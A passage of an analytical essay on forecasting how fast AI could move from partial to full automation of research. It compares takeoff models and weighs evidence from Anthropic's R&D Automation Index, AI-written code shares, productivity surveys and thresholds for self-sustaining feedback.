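| 50% | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁶·⁷ | 10³³·⁷ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| Crossing time | 3.4 years | 5.9 years | 7.3 years | 4.9 years |

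The rewritten curve puts all three extra OOMs between 20% and 50% automation, where AI still gives little help. A forecaster who thinks the hardest tasks got harder would put them in the top half instead. That gives a shorter crossing than either curve, because AI is already doing half of the research by then. The model's curve is therefore flawed, but this doesn't show that its crossings are too short.

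The trade-off between width and date also holds in the formula above, which contains no milestones below 20%. A wider gap there still makes the crossing end earlier. Tying the early milestones to the width only exaggerates this effect.

A deeper objection is that whatever makes the gap wide may also change other parts of the model. If practical obstacles keep AI from doing the harder tasks, they may also make it harder for AI to stand in for people in research, and companies may refuse to pay for models that need a lot of computing power to run. The critic made all three changes in the full model, raising the width from 4 OOMs to 7, lowering ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of running AI for longer to make up for a smaller training run. With these changes, the crossing both takes longer and ends later.

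In the simple calculation with unlimited AI labour, the wider gap and stronger bottlenecks together still bring full automation forward, from 16 years away to about 12. Davidson's estimate of how much running AI for longer helps suggests that removing that option would delay full automation by about five years, which is enough to reverse the result. The trade-off therefore holds when only the width of the gap changes. A forecaster who learns something that affects several settings has to change all of them.

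The critic also doubts that a crossing can take more than ten years only if full automation is very hard. Davidson argues that AI able to do a fifth of all work would attract so much investment, and speed up research so much, that a decade of progress should be enough unless the requirement is extreme. But progress might stall for lack of good training data, and disappointed investors might then withdraw. The model includes neither possibility, so the rarity of such slow crossings in the simulations is weak evidence of how likely they are.

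### GATE: investment as a choice

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, replaces the wake-up switch with an imaginary planner. The planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and other equipment, to get the most value from consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. In an optional version, the planner starts with several possible paths for AI and learns which one is right. This should lead to more cautious investment.

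The automation curve has three parts. The automated share stays at its initial value until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute, and stops at 100%. With the default initial share of 10%, the middle part is

automated share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (OOMs past the threshold / width)

The default requirement for full automation is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 OOMs above the largest run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). The default settings make the gap a fixed fraction of that distance. The paper gives the fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another, so the gap is either 5.9 or 5.6 OOMs.

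On the first figure, AI automates no tasks until effective compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁶, and then each OOM adds about 15 percentage points. AI reaches 20% of tasks at about 10³¹·², which leaves 5.3 OOMs to full automation. That is more than Davidson's central estimate of 4 OOMs, and it would take 4.4 years at the recent pace of 1.2 OOMs a year if growth didn't accelerate.

Part of the extra width may come from mismatched dates. *GATE* takes its requirement from Cotra's 2020 estimate but counts effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year between those dates, that progress would already have covered about 2.4 of the 10.8 OOMs by 2025. The default width would then fall from 5.9 OOMs to about 4.6.

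*GATE* also has a different feedback loop, in which automation raises output and the planner can invest the extra output in chips and research. Research progress depends on funding, but only weakly. With the default settings, a tenfold research budget makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast at first. The cost of adding chips also rises steeply with the speed of the expansion. Research should therefore contribute less to the acceleration than it does in the Full Takeoff Model, and spending on computing power should contribute more.

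*GATE* is an interactive tool, so the path it produces depends on the user's settings. According to its paper, the width of the gap is the main influence on how fast automation proceeds, which agrees with the simpler calculations.

### Running the Full Takeoff Model with newer data

In the original settings of the Full Takeoff Model, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year before wake-up. An update with data from late 2024 used 12x a year (1.08 OOMs), based on Epoch AI's measurements, and assumed that AI systems at that time could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With a distance of 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% of tasks, that assumption lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³².

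The new growth rates alone move full automation from 2040 to 2034, and the two changes together move it to 2028. In the central scenario, AI can do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. The crossing therefore takes two to three years.

Today's share of 2.5% is a judgement based on tests of short research tasks and interviews with researchers. It mainly affects when the crossing starts, because it determines how far today's AI is from 20%. The gap from 20% to 100% stays 4 OOMs wide whatever today's share is. That is arguably too wide for the new requirement, since Davidson's best guess for the width falls when full automation needs less compute. A gap of 3 OOMs would make the crossing about a quarter shorter.

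The yearly scenario also comes from a spreadsheet that leaves out most of AI's help until the final year. This omission has the opposite effect to the slowdown in spending and research that the update assumes. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate from newer data, but it doesn't come from a full run of the simulation.

### The AI Futures Project's eighteen months

The AI Futures Project forecasts a much shorter time for a similar-sounding period. It estimates that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to go from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses this estimate to study rules for slowing AI development.

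In Gan's version, computing power grows eightfold over 18 months, and research speed rises with its square root. Better AI adds a further tenfold gain, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Gan fits the model to the 18 months, so it illustrates how research could accelerate in that time but gives no independent support for the 18-month figure.

The period starts much later than the crossing from 20% to 100% does. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so an AI that has fully automated it is already helping researchers a lot. The period also ends later, because outperforming the top experts is harder than matching an ordinary professional.

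The later start matters a great deal. The following estimates assume that the Automated Coder arrives when AI can do half of all tasks, and they ignore the difference in end points. If AI only keeps pace with people, the second part of the crossing, from 50% to 100%, takes 39% of the total time. If that part took eighteen months, the whole crossing would take almost four years, longer than the median of the Full Takeoff Model. With abundant AI labour, the second part takes only 15% of the total time, so the whole crossing would take nearly ten years. The higher end point would shorten these estimates, but nobody has measured by how much.

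### Which results are comparable

| Model | Start | End | How AI's help feeds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, main simulations | 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 100% | Software and hardware research, economic growth | Median 2.9 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, lower requirement | 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 100% | The same | Median 1.7 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, research tasks | 20% of software and hardware research tasks | 100% | The same | Median 4.3 years |
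| Update with data from late 2024 | 20% of AI research tasks | 100% | Mostly in the final year | 2 to 3 years |
| GATE | 10% of labour tasks | 100% | Output, then investment in chips and research | A path that depends on the settings |
| AI Futures Project | AI automates all software engineering | AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything | AI research, with growing compute | 1.5 years |

The first two rows are directly comparable. The update is best compared with the third row, since both measure research tasks. On that comparison, the newer data shorten the crossing from 4.3 years to two or three. Comparing the update with the 2.9 years in the first row would hide most of that change. GATE's result can also be compared if its user measures from 20% automation, although its tasks include manual ones. The AI Futures Project's figure isn't comparable to any of the other rows.

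None of the rows gives the Full Takeoff Model's result for the whole economy at the recent pace, but scaling gives a rough estimate. Crossing a 4-OOM gap in 12 years without automation implies average baseline growth of 0.33 OOMs a year. If growth is instead 1.2 OOMs a year, and everything in the model speeds up in proportion, the best-guess crossing falls from five years to about 1.4. This is probably too short, because factories and training runs don't speed up in proportion.

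Automation shortens the crossing more in the Full Takeoff Model than in the hand calculations. In the model, it cuts the crossing to 42% of its constant-speed time. In the hand calculations, after corrections for crowded research, scarce compute and harder discoveries, AI's help cuts it to between 65% and 85%, which is 2.2 to 2.8 years for the same gap at the recent pace. Choosing one method over the other therefore changes the answer by a factor of two at most, far less than the uncertainty about the gap's width, which Davidson puts at 1 to 8 OOMs.

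## Judging how far the speed-up has gone so far

To apply any of these models from today, a forecaster has to know whether present AI is below, at or past the 20% mark. The available evidence conflicts. Estimates based on computing power range from two orders of magnitude short of the mark to two past it. Anthropic reports that Claude leads a quarter of the company's AI research, yet a few months earlier it put the overall gain to its research at well short of a doubling. Much of the disagreement arises because these figures measure different things.

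### Locating AI by its compute

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year for the five years after 2020, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take 243 (3⁵) times as much compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ 2020-FLOP. That is 2.9 OOMs short of the 10³² that Davidson thought AI would need to perform 20% of tasks. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the shortfall is only 1.4 OOMs.

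Other estimates of algorithmic progress widen the range further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates ranging from 2.5x a year, for the first stage of training at frontier scale, to 10x a year, for the whole process of building a model. The last column below extends each estimate to October 2026, assuming that training compute kept growing 5x a year.

| Growth in algorithms | Grok 4 in 2020-FLOP | Distance from 10³² | Distance in October 2026 |
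|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 5 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 OOMs short | 1.9 OOMs short |
| 3x a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.9 OOMs short | 1.4 OOMs short |
| 6x a year | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 OOMs short | 0.4 OOMs past |
| 10x a year | 5 × 10³¹ | 0.3 OOMs short | 1.8 OOMs past |

(The 3x row implies about 4 × 10³⁰ for October 2026, well above the 5 × 10²⁸ used earlier to limit the gap's width. The older figure started from PaLM's physical compute, left out the gains in algorithms between 2020 and 2022, and assumed slower growth after that.)

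The rows of the last column span almost 4 OOMs, as much as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap, so this method can't show whether the crossing has begun. It can still test his thresholds against what AI does now, and at 3x a year they fit poorly. On the curve in his Full Takeoff Model, AI can't do any tasks below 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, so Grok 4 shouldn't have been able to do any. By October 2026 AI should be able to do about 5% of tasks, a little short of the 6% at which investors "wake up". Yet AI capital spending is already close to 1% of world output. Investors may have paid in advance for abilities they expected later, but that doesn't explain why AI companies already hand most of their coding to AI.

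If AI can now do about a fifth of the work in AI research, the threshold for research tasks is the effective compute of present AI. That is 4 × 10³⁰ if algorithms improved 3x a year and 3 × 10³² if they improved 6x. Davidson's threshold of 10³² falls inside that range, so it could be more than an order of magnitude too high or slightly too low.

The median of 10³¹ for *full* automation in his alternative simulations looks too low. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the 20% mark would be at 10²⁷, and even at 3x a year Grok 4 would have been able to do about 60% of all cognitive tasks. Narrowing the gap to 2 OOMs avoids this problem but puts AI at about 80% by October 2026.

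All of this is based on AI research, and the threshold for the wider economy should be higher. Davidson estimated that AI would have to add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey reflects how firms have used AI, but AI could "readily perform" many more tasks than firms have given it, and nobody has a good count of those tasks.

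If AI still can't readily perform 20% of the economy's tasks, though, the newer compute figures narrow the gap. With full automation at 10³⁶ and present AI at 4 × 10³⁰, the gap is at most 5.4 OOMs, which rules out the top third of Davidson's range.

### What Anthropic's index counts

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

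Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. (Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Putting the index's 26% into the formula 1/(1 − x) gives a 35% rise in research input, but the true rise could be higher or lower. People still have to supervise the work that Claude leads, so not all of it counts towards x. The 26% also leaves out the large pieces of work that AI does at AL3, which would raise x.

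If the index's shares correspond to the time the work would have taken people without AI, about 26% of the work is AI-led, 64% is collaborative and 10% is mostly human.

- If AI saves half the human time on the work it leads and none on the rest, people still need 87% of the original time. That makes x 13% and the lower-bound speed-up 1.15.
- If AI saves 90% of the time on the work it leads and half on collaborative work, people need only 45% of the original time. That makes x 55% and the speed-up 2.2.

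The same index reading could result from Claude taking over people's work or from researchers giving it a lot of extra work that nobody would have done before. The extra work raises the AI-led share without reducing the work people do.

The speed of the rise is another reason for caution. On the straight line used earlier, with a gap of 4 OOMs, going from 1% to 26% would take 1.25 OOMs of effective compute. Anthropic's index rose that much in six months, which implies growth of 2.5 OOMs a year, twice the recent pace. The scale itself is a more likely explanation than AI improving that fast at research. A task moves up to AL4 once AI can do most of it from a single prompt, so a modest gain in reliability could move a lot of work to AL4 at once.

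OpenAI announced a similar milestone in September 2026. By its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. That sounds like something between AL3 and AL4, but the milestone doesn't specify what share of the work is automated. Outsiders can't check either company's claim in detail. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy centre at Georgetown University, says that information on research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic at least plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'.

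### More code than research

The other commonly cited measure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, it rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If we used 80% as x, research input would have risen at least fivefold.

Writing code is only part of building a model, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into research and engineering, and counts both writing code and overseeing training as engineering. If writing code once took a third of everyone's time and AI now did 80% of it perfectly, x would be about 27% and the lower bound would be 1.4.

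Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article reports that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

AI's share of code can also rise because AI writes code that people wouldn't have bothered to write. If AI wrote 90% of the code, the simple formula implies that engineers would be ten times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that they would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code".

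Counting lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A research note published by METR (2026) gives several reasons why this increase overstates the benefit. AI's code may be more than twice as long as a person's for the same function. AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Researchers may also be producing code that doesn't help their research because they enjoy having AI write it.

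These effects could account for most of the eightfold rise. For example, an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day might now merge 800. If the new code uses twice as many lines to do the same work, those 800 lines are worth 400 old ones. If 100 of those 400 do the engineer's normal work and the other 300 are a tenth as valuable, the day's output is worth 130 old lines, a 30% increase in useful output. These numbers are invented, but each is within the ranges that the note gives as plausible.

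### From faster people to faster progress

A more direct approach is to ask how much more productive AI makes people. Technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 estimated that it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff reported about 4 times in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which collects these figures, says the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. It also cites a 2025 study in which AI tools made software developers less productive. Researchers in this area would like a controlled trial with 2026 models inside an AI company.

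Even an accurate figure for people's productivity wouldn't be enough to work out how much research has sped up, because research also needs compute. In April, four months before the index reached 26%, the Mythos system card put the overall gain to Anthropic's research "well short of" twofold, as the METR note points out. That estimate is compatible with a large gain in people's productivity if such a gain produces a much smaller gain in research progress, but forecasters disagree about how much smaller.

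Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If the observed uplift was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate means that researchers working 40 times as fast would only double the pace of progress, and the post considers that effect far too small. Its own guess is that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough to double progress, and it gives a figure of about eightfold for the AI Futures Project's model. The METR note's guess is 3.5-fold.

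These guesses are easier to compare as exponents. If progress is proportional to labour raised to a power p, and doubling progress takes an uplift of U, then p = ln 2 / ln U. The last two columns apply each exponent to reported productivity gains.

| Whose estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | p | Progress with 2x uplift | Progress with 4x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's note | 3.5x | 0.55 | 1.47x | 2.15x |
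| Redwood Research | 5x | 0.43 | 1.35x | 1.82x |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8x | 0.33 | 1.26x | 1.59x |
| Anthropic | 40x | 0.19 | 1.14x | 1.30x |

A power law is a simplification, since scarce compute should make p fall as labour grows. Still, the lower three values are in or near the range of 0.1 to 0.35 discussed earlier for limited compute. With a twofold uplift, the top of the survey range, progress speeds up by less than 50% in every row. By contrast, according to Redwood Research's post, its author would "radically shorten" their timelines if the fourfold figure were true.

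### What the formulas predict at this stage

The table below gives predicted gains to compare with the measured ones. The middle columns show Davidson's lower and upper bounds on research input when AI can do 20% to 30% of research tasks. The last column shows both bounds raised to the power 0.3, the product of the exponents that correct for crowded research (0.6) and scarce compute (0.5).

| Share of research tasks | AI keeps pace with people | Unlimited AI labour | Software progress after corrections |
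|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x | 1.07x to 1.22x |
| 26% | 1.35x | 2.47x | 1.09x to 1.31x |
| 30% | 1.43x | 2.92x | 1.11x to 1.38x |

The survey range of 1.4 to 2 times falls between the two bounds, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. By the formulas, a gain of that size requires AI to do 29% to 50% of the tasks if it only keeps pace with people, but 11% to 21% with unlimited AI labour and Davidson's mild bottlenecks. A fourfold gain would need 75% in the first case and 37% in the second. The 75% figure is very hard to reconcile with an index on which Claude leads 26% of the work under supervision.

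At this stage the formulas predict very little visible acceleration. If software provides about 40% of the growth in effective compute, speeding it up by 9% to 31% raises the total growth rate by only 4% to 12%. On a chart of AI capabilities, that increase would be hard to distinguish from the effect of one unusually large training run.

In his May 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest possible signal of acceleration, but he thinks one striking recent result might come from a jump in training compute that developers can't sustain. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much. Epoch AI finds faster progress since early 2024 on its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. AI's help with research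 is an unlikely cause, because the faster trend began about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent.

The failure to find a doubling is therefore weak evidence against a fast crossing later. Hardly any models predict a doubling of overall progress with 26% of tasks automated, even among those that predict a crossing of a few months.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

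*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks a different question about the same evidence. If the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, would AI's own contribution be enough to keep progress accelerating? The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration" and finds that it requires

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

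All three terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index, and its calculation goes like this:

1. The return to research is the r of the earlier calculations. The paper puts it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). That is 15 points per OOM. The paper assumes better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in compute does.
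3. The product passes 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Gaining one more point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, it then takes 15% more research input to keep improving algorithms at the same rate. If the better model by itself increases research input by more than that, progress accelerates.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. For the feedback to have sustained itself between those two models, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is a productivity increase of only 9% per point. A twofold gain is about 4% per point, and a 1.4-fold gain is about 2%.

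The paper is right that the feedback has probably fallen short so far, but its 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms improve 3x a year. If they improved 6x a year, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall to about 9%, almost exactly what a fourfold gain implies. At 10x, the threshold would be about 7%. At these faster rates, the conclusion depends on whether the fourfold gain is real. A twofold gain would fall short at all three rates.

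But research inputs may now be growing much faster than 3x. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI companies now need more inputs to make the same progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The paper leaves this out because nobody has published what fraction of research spending goes to running AI.

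That fraction would allow a second estimate. The paper shows that the research gain per unit of capability should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor for how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a worse one. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. With the original threshold and a factor of 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI before the feedback sustained itself. With a factor of 0.15, even the entire budget wouldn't be enough. The factor is uncertain because it comes from combining separate studies of older models on different tasks, but companies know their spending shares and could release them.

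An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average gain is still 9% per point, but the gain over the last 4 is about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the same analysis, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Some evidence on research judgement is consistent with this. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

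A strong gain now could also be temporary. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If one stage of training uses half the compute and AI cuts that stage's use to almost none, overall efficiency nearly doubles, then stops rising until the other stage improves. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms while gaining much less at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback. Progress in AI research would then overstate how much of the economy's work AI could do.

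A separate METR (2026) note, which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The threshold for self-sustaining feedback assumes that compute and human effort have stopped growing, so it is the wrong test for the crossing from partial to full automation. Both are still growing, and while they do, AI can shorten the crossing substantially with feedback well below that threshold.
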